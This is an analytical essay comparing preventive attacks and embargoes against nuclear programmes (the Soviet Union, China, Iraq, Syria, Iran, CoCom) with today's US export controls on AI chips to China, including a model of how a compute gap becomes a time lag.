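By 1950 American officials had their own doubts about such a bargain. *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper sent to President Harry Truman that April, held that effective control would require the Soviet Union to open up so much that its whole system would have to change. It also argued that a ban on atomic weapons alone would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union, which had the larger army. The paper therefore called for limits on conventional forces at the same time, which made agreement even less likely.

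### Who wanted a preventive war

People who favoured attacking the Soviet Union had to overcome a widespread belief that Americans do not strike first. General Orvil Anderson of the air force tried to overcome it by redefining aggression. In an official report on the bombing of Japan, he argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to eventually destroy the United States, which would make destroying that force an act of defence.

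Gentile shows that similar ideas reached Truman. After the atomic tests at Bikini in 1946, a board of scientists and officers recommended that the United States revise its traditional view of aggression so that it could attack before an enemy did. When the Joint Chiefs sent Truman the report, they put brackets around these passages and told him that the choice was political. Truman never adopted the proposal. He wrote in his memoirs that war does not prevent anything "except peace", though Gentile thinks he was describing the late 1940s in terms of a deterrence policy that developed afterwards.

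Some prominent civilians wanted to use the monopoly to make threats. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued at times between 1945 and 1948 that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. Winston Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, told the American ambassador in 1948 that the West should threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless Soviet forces left Berlin and eastern Germany. Both hoped the Soviet Union would give way without a war.

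NSC 68 rejected both atomic threats and preventive war. It acknowledged that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into an agreement. It considered war as one of four courses but argued against a surprise attack because bombing would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, Soviet forces could still conquer most of Europe and Asia, many Americans would find the attack repugnant, and victory would not settle the contest of ideas. It recommended a rapid military build-up instead. It accepted that the United States should strike first, if it could, when a Soviet attack was about to begin, but that would be preemption rather than preventive war.

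The most public calls for war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, and the air force removed him as head of its war college. The timing makes sense because the Soviet Union now had a few bombs but little ability to drop them on the United States. American officials could see their advantage shrinking, but they still had far more bombs.

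In his article "A 'Wasting Asset'" (winter 1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg used declassified documents to argue that fear of a declining nuclear advantage strongly influenced American policy between 1949 and 1954. Discussing one of his later books in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012) credit him with showing that the impulse toward preventive war was stronger than many scholars had realised. Richard Betts notes that Trachtenberg had once thought otherwise and admitted that the evidence changed his mind. But Betts finds him too sympathetic to the reasoning for preventive war, and wishes he had said more about why the drawbacks outweigh it.

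The discussion continued under President Dwight Eisenhower, who wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, in September 1953 that permanent readiness for nuclear war might become so expensive that it led to war or dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. Powell likewise found that the rising cost of deterrence can give a state a motive for war. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the option of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower rejected it, and a policy paper at the end of the year ruled out preventive war.

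### The plans to stop China's bomb

A decade later, the United States faced the same choice over a much weaker rival. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show how seriously President John F. Kennedy's government took the idea of attacking China's nuclear sites. The documents show that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, led much of the effort, though he later dismissed the idea as mere talk.

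According to Trachtenberg's *History Teaches*, Kennedy told a journalist in 1961 that China would control South East Asia once it had the bomb. An official recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear facilities.

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon a list of ways to make China sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. The list began with propaganda and went on to sabotage, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air attacks and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But in their covering memo the Chiefs called open military force unrealistic, because China might retaliate, and even if it signed under pressure, nothing would ensure that it kept its word. They thought Soviet help might make the difference between a wider war and a quick Chinese surrender, but doubted that it was available.

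Kennedy tried to get that help. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. He had quarrelled bitterly with China, but he could hardly be seen plotting with the Americans against another communist state. He also told Harriman that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb.

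The planning went on without him. In September 1963 Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly so far inland without being shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that the Chiefs proposed studying a nuclear attack as well.

Burr and Richelson give much of the credit for the eventual restraint to Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department. In October 1963 he argued that a few Chinese bombs would not alter the balance of power in Asia. China would remain far more vulnerable to the United States than the United States was to China, so it would probably use its weapons to deter an attack. In April 1964 he examined the means of stopping the programme and found problems with all of them:

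- American bombers would need too many flights to destroy the sites completely.
- Taiwan's air force could not do the job alone, and the United States could not hide its help.
- Agents inside China could not carry out a ground attack, because there were not enough of them.
- A team of 100 saboteurs from Taiwan could do great damage, but could not destroy a whole facility.

Even a successful attack would gain perhaps four or five years. Johnson expected China to start again, probably underground and with better air defences.

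He also warned that the United States might not know about all the sites, and its intelligence turned out to be worse than he realised. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor they believed was at Baotou. But China was using highly enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson thought might never be finished. The plant had produced its first suitable uranium by January 1964. A raid on Baotou alone could therefore have started a conflict without stopping the test.

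On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than have the United States launch an unprovoked attack alone. They would consider bombing China's nuclear sites if war broke out for some other reason, and would ask the Soviet Union once more about joint action. Johnson agreed. Ten days later, the Soviet ambassador told McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

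Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969. That August the roles were reversed, when a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. The Americans did not encourage an attack. Burr and Richelson leave open whether the Soviet Union meant to carry one out. China agreed to border talks that autumn and kept its nuclear weapons, which by then included a hydrogen bomb.

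### Why neither state attacked

The shortage of bombs explains American restraint only until about 1948. By 1954 the United States had more than ten times as many bombs as the Soviet Union and still did not attack. Soviet strength in Europe is a better explanation for those years, because in a war the United States would probably have lost the allies it most wanted to protect. It does not explain the decision about China, though in that case the Americans worried about retaliation against Taiwan or their own bases.

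Moral objections clearly mattered, since they appear in secret papers as well as in speeches. But Kennedy still considered covert action, which suggests that the objections weighed more heavily against an open attack.

Poor intelligence could discourage an attack or make it come too late. Robert Johnson's doubts about the list of targets were a reason not to attack China. In 1949, the CIA was too confident that the Soviet Union needed more time to build a bomb, so anyone waiting until the last moment to attack would have missed the chance.

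Lyndon Johnson's government probably chose not to stop China from getting the bomb in 1964 mainly because it believed the United States could live with a nuclear China. Johnson was also running for election as the candidate of peace and wanted to avoid a war with China. But Trachtenberg notes that accepting a Chinese bomb meant, in the government's view, that it had to stand firm in Vietnam so that nobody would expect China to drive the Americans out of Asia.

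Robert Johnson's estimate of four or five years suggests a more general reason not to attack, since an attack would have delayed China's bomb but given China a stronger motive to build one. With hindsight, restraint looks right. Burr and Richelson observe that although Mao Zedong talked carelessly about nuclear war, China did not become more aggressive toward its neighbours after it had the bomb.

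### How far the comparison with AGI holds

The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years, about sixteen times as long as the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed in December 2026. In 1963, the Joint Chiefs took about four and a half months to plan the bombing of China's nuclear sites. A rival 93 days behind could catch up before such a plan was ready.

A lead in AGI might also grow faster than the American nuclear lead did, because AGI could help to improve itself. Atomic bombs did not help physicists design better bombs, and the American arsenal grew only as quickly as factories could produce it. But a larger lead is not always more useful. Between 1950 and 1954 the American advantage increased from 294 bombs to 1,553, yet war became more dangerous for the United States because the Soviet Union was gaining the ability to hit back. A rival might likewise be able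 to protect itself with an AGI well behind the leader's.

Both technologies need large industrial sites, and satellites can now find data centres far more easily than American intelligence could find Soviet reactors in the 1940s. But the mistake about Baotou shows that a government can photograph a site and still misunderstand its purpose. A nuclear test proves that a rival has succeeded. American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the Soviet test within days, whereas a rival could have AGI for months without providing comparable proof.

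AI also differs from the bomb in who owns it. The American government owned the bombs, the fissile material in them and the factories that made them, and no company lost customers when Congress made the technology secret. The leading AI models belong to private companies that earn their income by selling access to them. A president who wanted to preserve a monopoly on AGI would first have to restrict these American businesses, and a rival could learn much from their products in the meantime.

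The most important difference is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. In 1949 the Soviet Union could threaten Western Europe but not destroy American cities, and in 1964 China could threaten little beyond Taiwan and American bases in Asia. Attacking either would have been less dangerous than attacking China would be today, yet American presidents decided against it. This is a strong reason to expect restraint from a leader in AI, unless AGI had first undermined its rival's ability to retaliate.

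A government facing a rival's AGI could show less restraint. By the time Robert Johnson wrote his papers, the United States had lived with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union for fourteen years, so his colleagues had good evidence that deterrence could work. A government facing AGI for the first time would have no such experience to ease its fears.

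## What attacks and embargoes achieved against other programmes

American presidents chose not to attack the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes, but other governments, and later the United States, attacked weaker states that might have been building a bomb. Western countries also withheld technology from the Soviet bloc for more than forty years. Most of these efforts slowed the target's progress, but few stopped it.

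### Two raids on reactors

In June 1981, eight Israeli bombers wrecked Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor before it had started up, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel wanted to keep Saddam Hussein from using the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb, but it is doubtful that he could have. The reactor was poorly suited to the purpose, and France would probably have cut off its fuel if Iraq had cheated.

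*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the raid had mixed effects. It led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but it also forced the Iraqis to enrich uranium, a slower and more difficult route to a bomb. Although the programme was grossly inefficient, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb ten years later. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000, though former colleagues dispute much of his testimony. Nobody can reliably estimate how long the raid delayed Iraq, because that depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor if the raid had not happened.

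Most of the secret programme also survived the next attack. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, and United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty. A survey for the US Air Force concluded that the bombing had only inconvenienced the programme. The inspectors then dismantled it under ceasefire terms that Iraq had to accept because it had lost the war.

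Israel's other raid had a better result. On 6 September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a nearly finished reactor in eastern Syria, which North Korea had helped to build. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, cleared the site and put up another building there. Israel stayed silent for years, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. No evidence has emerged that he built a replacement, so the raid may well have ended the programme. But Syria had depended on foreign help and a single site, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war.

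### Stuxnet

The attacks on Iran's nuclear programme began with Stuxnet, a computer worm that most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel. It infected the control systems of the enrichment plant at Natanz, where centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The worm changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while the operators' screens displayed recordings of normal readings. Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, and outside researchers discovered the worm the following year.

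Obama administration officials reportedly believed the sabotage set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Inspectors' data suggest a much smaller effect, because Iran's total output of enriched uranium kept growing. Ivanka Barzashka, who analysed these data in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), even thought Iran might have benefited from learning where it was vulnerable. Iran replaced the broken machines and invested in cyber weapons of its own. American officials blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped data from some 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company.

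Stuxnet did not lead to a war, and Israel may have put off an air strike because of it. Those could have been larger benefits than breaking the centrifuges.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States tried to destroy Iran's nuclear programme by bombing it. Israel began on 13 June, and American forces struck the nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iranian officials have said the damage stopped all enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, but nobody outside Iran can verify this.

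The best public estimate of the delay comes from American intelligence assessments, which Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters described in May 2026. Analysts thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months before the strikes and in nine months to a year afterwards, so the strikes added around half a year. These figures measure how long Iran would need once it decided to build a bomb, and do not predict when it will have one. American agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, believe Iran stopped work on a warhead in 2003.

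The delay was short mainly because Iran probably kept its uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the agency's board, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began. That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched to 90 per cent, the usual weapons grade, and most of that enrichment work is already done. The agency's inspectors can no longer say where this uranium is. One research group thinks 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Iran stores the uranium in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so moving it would not require large vehicles.

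The attack also deprived the attackers of much of their information about Iran's programme. Inspectors had previously spent more than 1,000 person-days a year on Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with them. Iran agreed to new inspection procedures in September but abandoned the agreement in November. The bombing also prevented an inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

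On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Vice President JD Vance said the goal was to prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon, although President Donald Trump had other aims, including destroying Iran's ballistic missiles. Israel hit several nuclear sites, while American forces concentrated on Iran's leadership, armed forces and arms industry. After two months of war, Slattery and colleagues reported that American intelligence had not changed its estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb since the previous summer. Analysts suggested that few important nuclear targets remained within reach of bombs.

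These estimates may understate the damage. Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former inspector, thinks this makes an Iranian bomb less certain to work. He told the reporters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". The war also weakened the air defences that would protect a rushed attempt to build a bomb.

Iran appears to have responded by moving parts of its nuclear programme deeper underground. Israeli intelligence believes that it moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels under Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, in the autumn of 2025, according to *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more building there in 2026 than in any earlier year,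 which supports the idea that the site matters to Iran. By November, members of Iran's parliament were debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iran has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). That same month, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter.

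The 2026 war did far more harm than the raids on Iraq and Syria. Iran choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil supply. Ben Ari (2026) reports in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that the strait was still disrupted after six months and that the war was using up American military stocks. Iran did this damage without a nuclear weapon and despite being much weaker than its attackers.

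### When states attack, and whether it works

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) uses statistical models to compare these with cases in which states left a nuclear programme alone. Attacks and serious plans were more likely if the two states had fought before, if the state with the programme was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policies. A team reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of earlier fighting. This confirms the calculation but does not test the theory on new cases.

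In an earlier version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred states from attacking. This can be reconciled with the American decision to leave China alone in 1964, because the data include plans as well as attacks. They mainly show which programmes alarm other governments, and a government alarmed enough to plan an attack may still decide that the consequences would be too serious. The study also covers only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons. China today meets all three conditions from an American point of view, since the two countries fought in Korea, but unlike those targets it could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

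The same two scholars later studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007, ranging from Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway to Israel's bombing of the Syrian reactor. They found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. A leader in AI that acted early would face the same difficulty.

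Economic pressure appears to work best before a programme exists. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller analysed countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, using a new list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that since the late 1970s, when new American laws made the threat of sanctions credible, the threat had discouraged states that depended on the United States from starting programmes, but sanctions had mostly failed to stop programmes already under way. The states that went ahead were mostly isolated and had less to lose, so the sanctions America imposed look less effective than the policy as a whole.

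Miller's result gives a leader in AI little help against China, which already has a large AI industry. It may matter more for smaller countries that rely on American technology and have not yet decided whether to build their own.

### Britain and the German fleet

Before the First World War, Britain had the means to destroy Germany's growing navy but decided to outbuild it instead. Germany began a large naval expansion in 1898 under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who hoped to build a fleet strong enough that Britain would not risk fighting it. Until then, Germany would be in what he called a danger zone, with a fleet large enough to alarm Britain but too small to resist an attack.

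Germans had in mind the precedent of 1807, when Britain bombarded Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark, and seized the Danish fleet to keep it out of Napoleon's hands. The attack succeeded, but it drove Denmark into an alliance with Napoleon.

The fear of another Copenhagen had some basis. In February 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, said publicly that in a war the Royal Navy would strike before the other side had read about it in the newspapers. According to his memoirs, Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, privately suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should "Copenhagen" the German fleet, and the king told him he must be mad. The British government never adopted the idea, but early in 1907 parents in the port of Kiel kept their children home from school because of a rumour that Fisher was coming. Germany kept building warships, and fear of a British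 attack became one of the arguments for a stronger fleet.

Britain's own progress narrowed its naval lead over Germany for a time. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much better than earlier battleships that it made them all less valuable. Britain lost the most from this because it had the most older battleships, and Germany could compete in the new type from a more equal start. Britain responded by building faster. It also settled its disputes with France and Russia and moved more ships to home waters. When war began in 1914, Britain had about 29 dreadnoughts and Germany about 17. By then Germany had begun to put its army first, because it feared Russia and France more than it hoped to overtake the Royal Navy.

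This worked because Britain could see how many ships Germany was building and could afford to build more. A leader in AI may find a rival's progress much harder to measure. The idea of a danger zone also helps explain the follower's position, since it has good reason to fear an attack during these years even if the leader never plans one. In December 1912 Tirpitz asked the Kaiser to put off any war for 18 months, partly so that workers could finish widening the Kiel Canal for the new battleships.

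### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic technology from communist countries. Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, and a member could sell a listed item as an exception only if all the others agreed. CoCom lasted until 1994.

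The Soviet Union fell far behind in computing. In the late 1960s its leaders decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, announced in 1964, and the first copies went into production only in the early 1970s. Western analysts in the 1980s usually put the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at five to ten years. The CoCom embargo caused at most part of that lag, because Soviet industry was bad at turning research into reliable products and would have fallen behind anyway. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson found that the embargo had little effect on Soviet growth or military strength in its first two decades.

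The embargo also raised costs. East Germany tried to make its own memory chips, and by 1989 its planners reported that one type cost more than 500 marks to produce. The same chip sold for about 5 West German marks on the world market. Even adjusted for the lower value of the East German mark, the production cost was many times the world price.

The Soviet Union recovered some of the lost time through theft. In 1985 the American government published information from a Soviet intelligence source, including a Soviet estimate that stolen documents on the F-18 fighter had saved five years of development. Companies in allied countries also sold the Soviet Union restricted goods. In the early 1980s Norway's Kongsberg and a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba supplied machines and controls for shaping submarine propellers, which American officials said helped make Soviet submarines quieter.

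The controls also cost Western firms money. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that American export controls had cost the US economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Still, the embargo lasted for decades without causing a war, and it was the only one of these measures that a leading state kept up against a nuclear superpower.

### Who gets attacked, and how much time it buys

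States have mostly bombed the programmes of much weaker opponents. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were bombed and could not defend their airspace. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have caused terrible losses in Seoul, and the two governments made a deal instead. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Attacks on the facilities of a nuclear-armed state have been rare, but Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona during the Gulf War, without damaging it.

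The raid on Syria is the only attack that may have ended a nuclear programme by itself. Iraq gave up its programme after losing a war and admitting inspectors, and Iran still has the means to resume. Countries whose programmes survive an attack tend to hide or scatter the work, as Iraq and Iran did. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack can drive a programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

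A short delay could still matter more in AI if it gave the leader time to reach superintelligence first. The 2025 strikes set Iran back by roughly half a year, and adding that much to the best open-weight model's current 93-day lag would nearly triple it. But the leader would have to be sure that the attack had worked, and in Iran the attackers lost track of the most important material.

The record is also a biased sample. Governments choose targets they expect to be able to hit without too much harm to themselves, so past attacks probably make prevention look easier than it would be against a strong rival. Some attacks may also get credit for failures that would have happened anyway, since many states that explored nuclear weapons, such as Sweden and Switzerland, gave them up without being bombed. Miller's finding suggests a bias in the opposite direction, because a programme that never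 starts for fear of punishment does not appear among the successes. Successful sabotage may also remain secret. None of the bombed programmes belonged to a state with anything like China's industry, so the delays they suffered are a poor guide to what an attack on China's programme would achieve.

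## Slowing a rival by withholding chips

Since 2022 the United States has tried to stop China from getting the best AI chips and the machines that make them. These export controls are the main form of prevention now used in the contest over AI. Like the CoCom embargo on the Soviet bloc, they are meant to slow a nuclear-armed rival without a war.

### Why chips are the point of control

A company needs skilled researchers, data, good methods and compute to train a leading model. Governments can do little to stop methods from spreading, because researchers publish papers and change jobs. Chips are easier to withhold because somebody has to manufacture and ship them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that officials can count chips and detect the large data centres that hold them.

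A few companies, all in the United States or friendly countries, also dominate most stages of production:

| Stage | Main suppliers | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD and Google (United States) | Huawei |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Older ASML machines, and domestic ones in development |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials and Lam Research (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura, AMEC |
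| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT |

Lithography is the hardest stage to replace. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon, and only ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the finest patterns. The Dutch government has never let it sell one to China, so SMIC has to use older machines. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) explains that with these machines, SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC can. Huawei can compensate by making bigger chips, but these cost more and have more defects.

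The United States makes few of the finished chips, but it claims authority over foreign products made with American technology or software. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so Washington can forbid a Taiwanese company from making certain chips for a Chinese customer.

### The American rules and their stated aims

Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, explained the new policy in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. That aim has no upper limit, whereas a state that only wanted to avoid being dominated could stop once its lead was large enough.

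The first rules followed on 7 October. They required licences to sell China chips that exceeded certain limits on processing power and connection speed, or machines for making advanced chips. They also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The official reasons were narrower than Sullivan's and concerned weapons, military planning and human rights abuses.

Nvidia soon designed a chip for China, the A800, with connections just slow enough to be legal. The government extended the controls to the A800 in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which has much less processing power but plenty of fast memory, making it useful for running models. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines. This time the stated purpose of some of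 the rules was "to impair the capability" to make advanced chips.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into tiers and also controlled exports of some model weights. Chip companies and allied governments objected, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

President Donald Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed several times. His administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to license it in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December he said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has between six and seven times the H20's processing power by the measure the rules use. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review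 such sales. It limits shipments of a product to China to half the volume shipped to American customers. It also requires buyers to screen their own customers, and sellers to show that the exports will not take factory capacity away from American orders.

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives its aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes its main provisions:

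- Exporters need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, wherever the data centre is.
- The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which works out at about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.
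- Advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for certain American buyers.

The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. American policy therefore became stricter about chips but dropped a control on the models trained on them.

Congress wants to restrict sales further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach it and two related measures, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*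 (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the bill introduced the following week, which still has to become law, uses language from all three.

### How a compute gap becomes a time gap

A rival with fewer chips can match today's best model later, once better methods have reduced the compute needed. Suppose that the leader trains a model with an amount of compute C, and the rival has C/R. If better methods divide the compute needed by g each year, the rival will need C/gᵗ after t years. It can match the model when that has fallen to C/R, so the delay in years is:

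t = ln R / ln g

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This means g was about 2.8, with a plausible range from 1.8 to 5.3. The rate in 2026 is uncertain and may be higher. The example below assumes g is 3.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. If better methods cut the compute needed to match a given American model threefold each year, China would need two years to match it. If methods were now improving twice as fast, roughly the acceleration METR found in Anthropic's models, the compute needed would fall ninefold each year and the delay would be one year.

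| Leader's compute divided by rival's | Delay if g is 3 | Delay if g is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 14 months | 7 months |
| 7 | 21 months | 11 months |
| 9 | 24 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 27 months | 14 months |

Doubling the ratio always adds the same delay, about seven and a half months if g is 3. A leader with a large advantage in compute therefore gains only a little time by increasing it somewhat.

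The formula also assumes that the rival's compute does not grow. If it grows by a factor of h each year, the delay becomes ln R / (ln g + ln h). The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If China's grew that fast and g were 3, a ninefold gap would cause a delay of 11 or 12 months instead of two years. Controls can therefore lengthen the delay by slowing the growth of China's compute as well as by reducing what it has now.

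An intelligence explosion would shorten the rival's delay by making methods improve faster, but it might also shorten T, the time the leader needs to get from AGI to superintelligence, by about the same proportion. If both halved, the leader would be just as likely to reach superintelligence before its rival reached AGI. If the leader kept the new methods secret, however, the rival could not benefit from them, and its delay would not shorten in the same way.

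Compute also affects how fast each side finds new methods, because experiments and AI systems that do research both need it. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. The American laboratory could then match the Chinese laboratory's research with less than a third of its compute, and use the rest for safety and security. This is the best argument that chip controls could allow more time for caution.

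### Why Chinese models are closer than their chips suggest

Chinese models appear to be closer behind than these calculations imply. The best open-weight model trailed by 93 days in December 2026, and *America and China*, an article by Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, puts the American laboratories' lead at six to nine months. If g is 3 and the rival's compute does not grow, a leader with only 1.3 times the rival's compute would be expected to lead by 93 days, and one with only 2.3 times as much would be expected to lead by nine months.

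Part of the difference comes from comparing countries instead of laboratories. American compute is spread over several competing companies, which use much of it to serve customers, so no single model benefits from the whole national advantage. Chinese laboratories can also adopt published methods without paying for the experiments that led to them.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, saves even more. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation works better for staying close behind a leader than for overtaking one, and it doesn't work on a model that outsiders cannot use. A leader that kept its AGI for internal use would prevent rivals from distilling it, but would also give up revenue.

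Thieves can take models and methods that a company has never released. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI supercomputers to benefit China. Parrack warns that American laboratories are not on course to withstand attempts at theft by a determined state.

Chip controls would still matter if a rival stole the leader's model. With equally good models and nine times as much compute, the leader could run about nine copies for each one the rival ran. This advantage would help most with work that many copies can share, such as checking software for flaws, and less if a single copy could find a flaw that allowed serious damage.

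Chinese companies have also obtained more American chips than the rules were meant to allow. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Other Chinese companies rented American chips. The Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and in November 2026 it put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms on its list of restricted companies.

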